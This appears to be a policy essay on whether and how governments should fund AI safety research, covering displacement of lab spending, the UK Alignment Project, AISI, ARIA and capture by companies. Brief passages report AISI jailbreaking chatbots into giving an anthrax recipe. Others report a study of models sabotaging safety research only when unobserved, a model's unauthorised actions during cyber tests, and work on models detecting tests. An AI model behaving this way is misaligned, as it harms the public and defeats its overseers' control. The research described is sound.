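*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) points out that most research spending is salaries and that the number of scientists changes slowly, so much of any increase in government spending goes into higher pay. American wage data showed the effect most clearly for scientists and engineers in defence-related fields, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of research policy's effects may be 30% to 50% too high.

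Higher pay also affects companies that receive no public money. Goolsbee's example, quoted in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, is a computer manufacturer that must pay its electrical engineers more because the government is hiring them. If the labs spend £500 million a year on people with a certain skill, and a £10 million grant programme raises those people's pay by 1%, the labs' budgets buy £5 million less research. That cancels half of the grant, not counting the projects that the labs have dropped.

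Whether public money adds AI safety research or mostly raises salaries depends on whom a programme hires. People who have run experiments on the newest models are scarce, and most of them work for the labs. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes safety research moving out of universities and into companies and nonprofits, which have more resources and can move faster. Newcomers are easier to find, judging by the competition for the Cooperative AI Foundation's fellowships. UK AISI arranged the Alignment Project's research questions by discipline to attract people from many fields. A mathematician who moves into alignment adds to safety research, though at some loss to mathematics. Grants for computing time should also raise salaries less than grants for staff.

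### Do commercial incentives fix the total?

Since the Hugging Face break-in, some writers on AI safety forums have argued that outside money for commercially useful safety research adds almost nothing. They reason that a lab can spend each pound either on safety or on making its models more capable. Safety research protects the lab's brand and helps it avoid lawsuits and regulation, so the lab keeps spending on safety until another pound there would earn no more than another pound spent on capability.

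Let *x*\* be the amount of safety research at which this happens. If a government pays for an amount *y* of the same research and publishes it, the lab needs to do only *x*\* − *y* itself. The total is still *x*\*, and the lab can spend the money it saves on capability. Every other lab that uses the results saves money too. In Tsoy's model of chatbot safety, cuts in the lab's own research offset public funding in the same way.

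On this view, funders should choose research that labs have little commercial reason to do. Candidates include ambitious alignment research that might matter only for much more capable systems, and ways of verifying that countries are keeping to an AI treaty. The same writers say that preventing small accidents might even delay the warning signs that make governments act. They concede that some labs may spend a little on catastrophic risk for reasons other than profit, and that a researcher who cares about the danger may do better work than commercial pressure requires. They also doubt that funders have wasted much money so far on work labs would have done anyway, because until recently labs had weak commercial reasons to do research relevant to catastrophic risk.

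Companies' investment in research roughly follows its private returns. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, matched 800,000 company publications to the patents that cited them. Companies did more research when they used it in their own inventions and less when rivals used it.

But public money fully replaces a lab's own spending only if several assumptions hold, and some of them often fail. One is that the lab can use the outside research in place of its own. Universities usually work on small, openly available models, so a lab would still have to test whether a method worked on its newest system, and would save only part of the cost.

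The outside research must also leave the value of the lab's own research unchanged. The history of AI control suggests that it doesn't. The early outside research gave OpenAI and Anthropic something worth paying for, so outside money raised *x*\* in the notation above.

Displacement also cannot exceed what the labs would have spent. If all the labs together would spend £5 million on research into collusion between different companies' agents, and a government funds £20 million, at least £15 million is additional. If the labs would spend nothing, the grant displaces none of their spending. The displacement argument therefore applies much better to human-feedback research than to research on conflict and collusion.

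A single-lab model also leaves out the waste that occurs when several labs solve the same problem in secret. Suppose ten labs would each spend £2 million developing similar tests. One £2 million public project could displace that £20 million of private spending with no loss of knowledge. Labs that would never have paid for the tests would also get them for free, and those labs may need them most.

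Finally, the argument depends on managers balancing safety against capability finely enough to notice what outsiders are doing. But managers set budgets for months at a time, using uncertain forecasts, and their own convictions influence those budgets. I therefore expect grants for commercially useful research to displace a good deal of lab research over several years, but rarely all of it.

### When duplication is useful

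Some research is worth repeating even if a lab has already done it. Anthropic, for example, tested its own filters against attacks it chose, and it benefits from a good result. People deciding whether to rely on the filters would learn something if a university repeated the test, even though the repeat would involve no new method and might not count as additional under a strict measure.

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was this kind of useful duplication, since OpenAI had its own account of what its agents had done. According to Platformer, three researchers worked on the investigation over six days and published a 91-page report.

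A second check is most useful when it differs from the first. Suppose a company's tests miss 20% of dangerous faults. If outside testers also miss 20%, but for unrelated reasons, the two sets of tests together miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If the outsiders reuse the company's questions and code, they will miss mostly the same faults, and the combined miss rate will stay near 20%. Independent replication therefore needs its own methods as well as its own funding.

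This is no defence of duplicating everything. Outside checks matter most for dangers that customers cannot see for themselves.

### A test for funders

In *The R&D Boondoggle*, Wallsten argued that governments should reward officials for funding proposals that benefit society, but not for funding projects that firms would undertake anyway. Wallsten conceded that this would be difficult to do.

A funder of AI safety research could start by asking whether a lab would do the proposed work within a couple of years without the grant. If so, would a public version help other labs, or help check a company's claim about its own model? The funder could also ask whether the money would bring in new people and computing time or mostly raise the pay of researchers already in the field.

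The funder can't rely on applicants' answers alone, because every applicant gains by saying nobody else would do the work. It could ask the labs in confidence what they have already done. It could also track the projects it narrowly rejected, borrowing the idea behind the NIH study. If labs or other funders soon paid for most of those projects, the programme is probably adding little.

The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund, which offers academics and nonprofits £50,000 to £200,000 a project, is already for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to the institute's *Grants*.

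The Alignment Project's agenda starts from two problems: how to stop AI systems from endangering collective security even if they try to, and how to design systems that do not try. UK AISI covers some subjects in more detail, largely because it and its collaborators have worked on them, and it warns applicants not to read this as a ranking. It also suggests looking for ideas in lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood. A lab's list might contain problems it won't work on and hopes others will solve, or problems it is about to work on itself, and a funder would still have to find out which.

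## Can a state fund or run this research well?

A government that knows which research the labs neglect still has to get somebody to do it. It can give grants to universities and nonprofits, leaving most of the ideas and management to the applicants. It can hire researchers as public employees, who also advise ministers. Or it can run a directed programme, in which an official sets a goal, divides the work among teams and cancels the parts that stop looking useful. Britain has done all three since 2023, so most of the evidence comes from there.

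### Grants: the Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 to fund research on making AI systems act as people intend, known as alignment. The fund began with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each and for a share of up to £5 million in Amazon computing credits. Private investors also offered money to alignment start-ups. Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time".

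An analysis in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* found that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of such work, had paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. The British fund opened with about $20 million, so it was a large addition to a small field. (Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder.)

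UK AISI's alignment fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff checked each one for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team, and asked 101 applicants for a full proposal. They helped these applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals. In February 2026 the institute announced 60 winners. By then new partners, including OpenAI and Microsoft, had brought the fund to £27 million, so the average project received about £450,000.

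Fewer than one applicant in thirteen won a grant. Demand exceeded the money, but it is harder to tell how much good research went unfunded. Giving the average grant to each of the 41 shortlisted proposals that failed would have cost about £18 million more. That figure overstates the shortfall if reviewers rejected some of them for being weak, and understates it if staff had already dropped good proposals because they knew the money would run out.

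Competing for grants also takes time that applicants could have spent on research. If each of the 800 applicants spent one working week on a first application, they spent about 17 years in total. At £100,000 a year per researcher, £27 million pays for 270 years of work, so the applications took around 6% as much time as the grants funded. Full proposals from all 800 would have taken several times as long.

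The three projects that UK AISI describes as illustrations have little in common. LawZero, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, communicating in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems, including what a system should forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which might let engineers predict what kind of model a training run will produce.

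This variety counts in the fund's favour, because a funder that followed academic fashion would have supported mostly interpretability and training methods. The fund also brought economists and other newcomers into the field.

The fund's agenda was less balanced than its choice of winners. Many of its questions concerned scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* acknowledges the imbalance and promises to cover other areas in similar detail. One of the main techniques for scalable oversight is debate between two AI systems, which Irving helped to invent. Bengio, whose nonprofit won a grant, sits on the advisory board that guides the fund's research focus, according to UK AISI. Such overlaps are hard to avoid when only a few dozen people know a subject well, but they can lead a state fund's agenda to reflect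 its advisers' preferences.

Few results have appeared yet. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, published in September 2026, is one early paper that credits a grant. Midtraining comes between a model's first broad training and its final tuning, and developers can use it to teach the model how it ought to behave. OpenAI published a study of the method in March, so the labs hardly neglect the subject. An outside test is still useful because labs may come to rely on the method, but Coefficient Giving shared the cost of this one, and it might have happened without public money.

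Another grant supports work on models that detect when someone is testing them. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026), a German research centre, has promised to release the project's benchmarks, training recipes and code as open source. Any company could then use all of it immediately and for free, as the public-goods argument requires of public research.

The fund's main failing so far is inconsistency. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced that a second round would open that summer. A later notice on UK AISI's website, *The Alignment Project*, said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. The notice gave no reason. Hundreds of unsuccessful applicants had been told to expect another chance within months. A mathematician deciding whether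 to move into alignment also needs to know that funding will be available in two or three years.

AISI's Challenge Fund for smaller grants promises a decision within four weeks of a full application, which is fast for a government. But it pays monthly in arrears, once researchers have reported on agreed milestones. Unlike a university, which can wait for the money, a new nonprofit may have to find the first months' salaries elsewhere.

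Money for AI research in general is not scarce either. UK Research and Innovation, the main state funder of science, has committed £1.6 billion to AI for 2026 to 2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. The Alignment Project's £27 million, part of which came from companies, charities and foreign governments, is less than 2% of that, so a second round would have cost little by comparison.

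### Civil servants who test models

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, founded AISI in November 2023, after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told him that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected. Its strongest record is in testing. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that its staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. In one session, four of them sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave a recipe for anthrax. Staff also got round the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The institute passes such findings to the companies, which try to fix the faults.

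In April 2026 Anthropic kept its new model, Mythos, from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement. Security experts cited the findings widely. Few academic groups could have got access to the model or worked as fast.

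The institute has also produced knowledge that no single company needs. *Science* published its study of how chatbots change people's political opinions. In tests of hacking ability, UK AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Ministers can use the gap to estimate how soon a dangerous ability in a closed model will be available to everyone.

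AISI's research on misaligned goals is at an earlier stage. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave models simulated jobs as research assistants inside a frontier lab and watched for sabotage of safety research. They also asked the models to distinguish real use from tests, and all the models did little better than chance. But Souly and colleagues warn that their tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when confident of escaping notice, or that waits for some other trigger.

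The institute had a serious failure of its own in July 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during AISI's cyber tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* while others at the institute tightened its security.

Because of its legal position, AISI cannot compel companies to do anything, and they do not tell its researchers how they train their leading models. A tester who knew which behaviour a company had rewarded during training would have a better idea of which hidden goals to look for. Without that information, AISI's staff must examine a finished model much as a customer would, though with more skill and better computers.

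AISI also keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. This is sensible for a method of defeating a model's weapons safeguards. But research that only a few organisations can read is not a public good in the economists' sense, so the public-goods argument supports this part of AISI's work less directly. National security, which is itself a public good, is a better justification.

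Pay is the most obvious constraint, because a state cannot outbid AI companies for staff. Apart from senior leaders, the institute's staff can earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000). Many turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies, and those people earn at most about a tenth of what they were offered. Raising the pay of 100 technical staff by £100,000 each would cost £10 million a year, about 15% of the institute's stated annual budget, and would still leave them earning far less than the companies offer.

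AISI still recruits senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some of whom call the job a "tour of duty". Relying on such sacrifice is a weakness because a tour of duty is temporary. In May 2026 the institute had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, and by November it had two new directors. UK AISI's *Current openings at AI Security Institute* includes a call for prospective research directors to get in touch and an advertisement for a post leading part of the alignment team's work.

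The most prominent departure was Irving's, in 2026, to found Resolution. Several AISI colleagues are joining him. Jacob Pfau, who had posted the AISI alignment team's research on the forum LessWrong, also posted Resolution's launch announcement there. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving gives family reasons for moving back to California, calls the institute his favourite job to date and says he will stay on as an adviser. His account doesn't support blaming pay or bureaucracy for his departure.

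He also writes that working in government had in many ways become easier, and that when AISI's staff used their freedom to do things differently and got results, officials tended to give them more. This is one person's view, and he was recruiting for his old job when he wrote it, but it fits the institute's growth. It suggests that a new public body should start with a small remit in which it can show quick results.

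Irving had left the labs for different reasons. In *Why I joined AISI*, he wrote that market forces put constant pressure on labs to favour speed over caution, and that technical work close to policy was even shorter of people than safety research in general. He now thinks AISI's work is sometimes good because the institute is inside government, and sometimes simply because it is an independent research organisation full of talented people. The first kind of work includes advising ministers and negotiating international commitments. The second could be done almost anywhere with money, computers and access to models, which is why he can leave and continue his research.

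Whether research benefits from being done inside government matters for how a state divides its budget. Officials can test models for weapons risks with help from intelligence agencies, which a university cannot do. Proving a theorem about when a model's goals stay fixed gains little from being done in government, and the researchers may prefer a nonprofit's salaries and its freedom from ministerial business. Irving's time at AISI shows how that business can draw a researcher away from their subject. When he arrived, about 80% of his technical advice concerned one narrow research subject, but by the end about 80% was spread across most of AISI's teams. His promotion to chief scientist explains part of that shift, but he still had less time for alignment, the field he knew best.

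The demands on the AI Security Institute (AISI) are increasing. In late November 2026 its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham made the letter public the next day. He also promised other countries the institute's expertise, offered companies independent evaluations of their models and announced that AISI would publish details of new international standards, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). These tasks are all useful, but they need the same few experts, and long-term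 research is the easiest work to postpone.

Losing those experts would hurt the grants too. AISI's alignment team helps applicants shape their projects and gives them an experienced researcher to discuss ideas with. A ministry without such people would have to choose among proposals it could not judge. The departures may have contributed to the lack of a second funding round, though nobody at AISI has said so.

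### Safeguarded AI

ARIA, the state agency for high-risk research, gives individuals more discretion. Each programme has a director who may change its course before the evidence is complete. Its Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million, more than twice the Alignment Project's total, and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad.

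His original plan was to let people use powerful AI without having to trust it. Suppose a company wants an AI system to control a power grid. People first write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what must not happen, such as the probability of a blackout exceeding a set limit. The AI system then proposes a way to run the grid and supplies a proof that it meets the specification. A small, simple program that people can inspect checks the proof, and only a proposal that passes is used on the real grid. Finding such a proof may be extremely hard, but checking one is much easier, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it.

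This "gatekeeper" would protect people even from an AI with a misaligned goal, as long as the mathematical model and the specification were right. Those are big assumptions, since a proof covers only what the mathematical model of the grid includes. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann describes the political hope that successful demonstrations would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only through such checks. Few labs would pay for research whose success might limit how they can sell their products, so the plan was a good candidate for public money.

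| Part of the programme | Original plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Mathematical languages, proof software and ways for people to review proofs | ARIA enlarged it and had allocated all its funds by May 2026 |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one nonprofit to train the AI systems | ARIA cancelled it in 2025 and moved the money to tooling |
| Applications | Demonstrations in fields such as energy, clinical trials and telecommunications | ARIA shifted the focus to cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects |

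The cancellation came quickly, after up to five teams had already received money to spend three and a half months preparing bids for the £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls that shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues he would probably choose none of the bids, because frontier models were improving so fast that they would soon have the necessary abilities. A colleague asked whether they could stop, and ARIA's chief executive agreed during a call.

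Dalrymple had applied the test of additionality to his own programme and found that £18 million of it would fail. Public funders rarely do this, because officials usually prefer the safe projects that David and colleagues described. But the decision also hurt applicants. A flexible funder is less predictable than a rigid one, and teams that had spent months on their bids will be more cautious about ARIA's next call.

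The programme's aims have changed along with its methods. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. The eight new projects described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The aim is to use AI to write software with mathematical proofs of its security. The *Safeguarded AI* funding page still invites proposals for such software. Funded teams develop it in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks it.

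Better software would limit what a criminal or a rogue AI agent could do, and much of the benefit would go to people who pay nothing. But most of this work strengthens the targets of attacks without making the AI systems less dangerous. Large software companies also have commercial reasons to fix their products. The new projects may be a better use of £22 million than the old ones, though they are further from the research that frontier labs neglect.

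Completed work is modest so far. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those supply chains, and is now testing tools with companies. The harder goal, verifying systems too complicated for existing methods, will remain unproven until at least 2027. ARIA was set up to fund risky research like this, so failure would not show that the programme was badly run. The stronger criticism is that Britain put £59 million behind one family of ideas. A change in the director's forecasts could therefore redirect almost a third of the budget at once, whereas sixty grants to unrelated teams spread that risk.

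### The United States

In July 2025, a week before the Alignment Project began, the White House published an AI Action Plan that called for investment in interpretability and robustness research. The United States has more universities and AI researchers than Britain, and most of the frontier labs, so a serious grant programme there could have been far larger.

Since then, most of the money has gone elsewhere. CAISI, the American testing centre, got less for fiscal 2026 than the minimum that IFP estimated, and NIST's request for 2027 would add only $5 million for research and published evaluations. In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for data, facilities and awards to support the use of AI in science, as Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. That is a thousand times the increase NIST requested for research, though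 Kovac gives no period for the $5 billion. Defence agencies also fund AI research, so total public funding for safety may be larger than the civilian budgets alone.

The $5 billion comes out of the budgets of existing agencies, including the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the country's university research. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. When lawmakers asked him about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the government had held up, he said he did not know the details.

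A proposed rule would also let political appointees, rather than other scientists, choose which grant proposals receive money. Thousands of scientists, including several Nobel laureates, objected. Kratsios replied that too few grants aimed at groundbreaking ideas and that awards would still depend on merit. His complaint about the grants has some force, since peer reviewers can be conservative, and ARIA also lets one person overrule the usual preferences. But ARIA's directors are technical specialists, each responsible for one programme, while an appointee might have to judge proposals in fields from soil chemistry to neural networks as an election approaches.

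For AI safety, unreliable funding may do more harm than a small budget. A doctoral student cannot plan a four-year project around a grant that an official may freeze in its second year. CAISI's funding is similarly insecure because Congress sets it one year at a time. Even so, the administration's interest in testing may be growing. The Star reported that in May 2026 the administration was considering rules for vetting AI models that partly resembled the British approach.

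### Canada joins another country's fund

Canada has taken a cheaper approach. Its AI Safety Institute runs a research programme through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and both organisations joined the Alignment Project at its launch. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reported that the programme was funding four Canadian researchers chosen through the project, including Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, who work on making advanced AI more trustworthy.

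This arrangement eases a problem that Blomquist and colleagues described, in which every country waits for another to pay. Each country can show its voters that money went to its own universities, while every country can use the findings. Canada also did not need to design its own competition or recruit its own reviewers. Australia's AI Safety Institute joined in February 2026.

The drawback is that the partners depend on one government. When Britain decided against a similar round in 2026, its partners also lost their way of funding the research. A joint fund with its own staff and several years of committed money would be more stable, but governments would have to give up some control over it.

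### Did the new name change the research?

Britain's AI Safety Institute expanded its research on misaligned goals after it became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The new name had suggested a turn towards hackers and hostile states and away from such speculative dangers. When Irving arrived in April 2024, most of the institute's technical work was testing models' dangerous abilities and safeguards. The Alignment Project, its largest investment in research on misaligned goals, began five months after the renaming.

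The wording did change. Both of the project's central questions are about how to stop AI systems from taking actions that endanger "our collective security". But AISI has also continued work on subjects that fit its new name less well, and its Human Influence team is still recruiting. Nobody can tell what AISI would have studied under its old name, and small projects may have ended unnoticed, but ministers do not seem to have redirected its main research.

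Changes of government have not damaged the institute either. Sunak was a Conservative, and his Labour successors, Keir Starmer and then Burnham, kept it. Burnham credited Sunak with founding "a global asset" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Support from both main parties helps protect it. The American centre has also lost the word "Safety" from its name, and its budget request allocates more than twice as much new money to rapid testing as to research.

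Events probably influence British priorities more than names do. Burnham told Parliament in November that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. The October Budget had already put £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, and Safeguarded AI has also moved towards cybersecurity. Voters notice when a hospital's computers stop working, but they are no more likely than a lab's customers to notice progress on the theory of hidden goals. A government under pressure may therefore neglect the same research that the labs do unless it sets aside money for it in advance.

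## Would the companies capture a public programme?

A government that pays for research the labs neglect will still need the labs' help, because the labs own the models, employ many of the people who understand them, and have begun to contribute money. Critics therefore worry about capture, the steering of a public body towards the interests of the companies it deals with. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition of capture as special interests affecting state intervention "in any of its forms", which covers a grant programme as well as a regulator.

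Frontier AI meets the three conditions that *Law Proofing the Future* describes as making capture more likely: the technology changes fast, companies know more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture can happen without corruption. An official who doesn't understand the newest models might ask the engineers who built them what to study, get an honest answer and copy it into a call for proposals. The answer will leave out whatever the engineers seldom think about.

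For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues asked 17 experts how companies influence American AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or shaping which questions policymakers take up. Ten mentioned academic capture, in which industry influences the scholars whom officials rely on, and nine mentioned information management, in which companies control what officials learn. Seven mentioned cultural capture through status, in which officials defer to people they admire. These are opinions about regulation, not measurements, but each mechanism could also affect a research funder. Companies could influence it through money, control over access to models, staff exchanges with public bodies, and the choice of topics.

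### Company money

OpenAI has pledged £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, according to the UK government. That is about a fifth of the fund's £27 million and would pay for roughly twelve average projects. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also contribute, so the companies' combined share is larger.

One reading is that these contributions help to reduce free-riding. Firms that each gain too little to fund a project alone can still pay part of its cost, which leaves less for taxpayers. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, gave a similar reason for contributing when she said that no organisation working alone would solve the hardest problems, and that the field needed independent teams testing different approaches. Without a compulsory levy, though, some firms can still free-ride. Google and Meta are not among the listed backers but can read the papers and use the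 results for free.

On the other reading, the money buys the companies influence cheaply. David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, announced the pledge at an international summit in India and called the two new sponsors' support "invaluable". Such praise is useful to a company that hopes to avoid strict rules.

A sponsor could also threaten to leave. Suppose AISI had a finding that would embarrass OpenAI, and believed that publishing it carried a one-in-ten chance of losing the whole £5.6 million. The expected loss would be £560,000, less than 1% of the institute's stated annual budget, so it could afford to publish. The Alignment Project is more vulnerable to such a threat than the institute as a whole, because any future round may need sponsors. The government planned a second round for summer 2026, but the institute later called a similar programme unlikely that year.

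Companies have a larger role in the new AI Biosecurity Lab. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to twice that amount. Their share consists of computing and model credits, access to models and technical support. Stan (2026) notes in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that none of it is cash. If supplying it costs the companies a quarter of its stated value, their real contribution is at most £50 million, or a third of the combined total.

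Credits for one company's models also tie the recipient to that company more closely than cash does. The lab's scientists will probably build their tools around the models they can use for free, and switching later would be expensive. The scientists' first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Dependence on a company may do little harm in that work, but it would matter much more if the government asked the same lab to judge whether its sponsors' models help people make weapons.

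Nvidia has also pledged $250 million of computing power to British AI safety research, Stan reports. It sells chips to many AI developers, so it has less reason than OpenAI to care how a particular chatbot does in a test. But it has a strong interest in the growth of the whole industry, and might not welcome research that supported a pause in training larger models.

### Access to models

According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, in 2024 the institute, then a few months old, could not test some developers' models before release, even though companies had agreed to such testing at the Bletchley Park summit. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the next government to name any developer that refused.

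By April 2026 access was much better, and AISI received Anthropic's Mythos when the public did not. Then, on 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), the White House had reportedly asked both companies to withhold the models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. The White House reportedly wanted to make sure American systems were secure before foreign partners received them (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026).

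The administration later reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the interruption lasted 17 days and that AISI's access depends on the companies' goodwill.

The episode is weak evidence of capture by companies, since the pressure came from a government. But it shows how easily AISI can lose the access its most distinctive work depends on. Other donors could replace £5.6 million, but only Anthropic can provide access to its unreleased models. AISI therefore has a reason to avoid annoying the companies, even if none of them ever threatens it.

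Companies also have reasons to cooperate. AISI's testers find faults for them at public expense, and a refusal would look bad. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, told The New York Times, in an article that The Star reprinted, that companies try to fix the problems and "actually strengthen their system with us". Cooperation works best when a company wants to fix the fault. A finding that a model is too dangerous to release would strain the relationship much more.

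University researchers with public grants have less to offer a lab than AISI does. If a project needs the newest models, the lab can block it by refusing access, even if the selection panel approves it. Publicly funded research on openly available models avoids this problem, but its results may not apply to the most capable models.

### People who have worked for both

AISI has recruited much of its senior staff from the industry it tests. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister on AI, according to the institute. Between them, Irving and the research director, Chris Summerfield, had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

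People hired from the labs may bring the labs' assumptions, but they also know how the labs work and what their managers would prefer not to discuss. Irving, who has worked at two of the labs, is one of the most forceful critics of their narrow choice of research. A government that refused to hire from the labs would lose that knowledge and rely even more on what the companies chose to tell it.

The incentives are worse when people move from the public programme to the companies than when they move the other way. A tester who hopes to earn ten times as much at a lab next year has a reason not to antagonise it. AISI's staff include people who have turned down offers of that size, which is reassuring, but they could change their minds.

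Investments can also create conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and, as of May 2026, could soon be worth $900 billion, according to The Star. That is 225 times as much, although a stake would have grown by less if the company issued new shares. Hogarth removed the conflict completely at great personal cost, and a government can't expect every official to do the same.

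ARIA had a more serious problem when its chair, Matt Clifford, accepted a job at Anthropic while planning to stay in the post. Clifford had also advised the prime minister on AI. According to a letter from the science minister to MPs (McDonald, 2026), officials learned of the plan on 31 July. In August they agreed that Clifford would take no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic and would not use ARIA's information to Anthropic's advantage.

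The job became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the job "a global lobbying role" and the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford resigned on 6 September but remained as interim chair until 6 November. McDonald wrote that ARIA would not agree any partnerships with Anthropic during that period and would report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards.

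Onwurah asked about commercially valuable information and whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal to resolve. She did not allege that Clifford had steered money to Anthropic. ARIA's programmes on Safeguarded AI and on AI agents could both affect what Anthropic sells, and ARIA and Anthropic also both back the Alignment Project. Officials had judged the conflict manageable, but the arrangement ended four days after the public learned of it. After Clifford resigned, the committee's chair said that "questions remain", according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

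### Who chose the topics?

If the sponsors had steered the Alignment Project, its grants would probably resemble their own research. Most of the labs' papers in the 2024 count concerned human feedback or interpretability, but the three winning projects that UK AISI gives as examples have little to do with either. According to UK AISI, two of the fund's advisers, Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, support it because it seeks provable guarantees. The labs publish little work on such guarantees.

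One early result, the outside test of midtraining, concerns a subject that OpenAI studies. But a company that wanted to control the funder would not choose an outside attack on its methods. OpenAI's money also became public on the day the government announced the winners, after applicants had written their proposals. Anthropic joined earlier and so had more chance to influence the agenda, though these projects show no sign that it did.

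The companies could more plausibly influence the fund through its advisory board, which guides its research focus. The board's members include Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind. The government lists another member, Zico Kolter, as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, but he also joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024. Kolter is a leading researcher on attacks against AI systems, so AISI had good reason to want his advice. The government's list should still include his OpenAI role, especially since OpenAI provides a fifth of the fund's money.

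Companies could skew a public programme without influencing its grants, because they can choose which subjects to sponsor. They benefit from progress in alignment, and biosecurity research can use their models as tools. They might be less willing to sponsor research into how chatbots harm teenagers, or into whether a lab kept its safety promises. If ministers build programmes around the subjects for which companies offer money, the neglected subjects will stay neglected. Google DeepMind's contribution to the call for multi-agent research shows that companies will sometimes fund work that markets are unlikely to support. But a government can't count on that, so it would need to fund the subjects least attractive to companies entirely from taxes.

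Groups other than companies could also try to influence a public programme. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out, while schools, doctors, lawyers and the media might all press a central AI regulator to protect their own interests. A research fund would face similar pressure from universities that want grants and security agencies that want work on cyber attacks, so removing company money would reduce only one source of pressure.

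### What AISI publishes and what it keeps back

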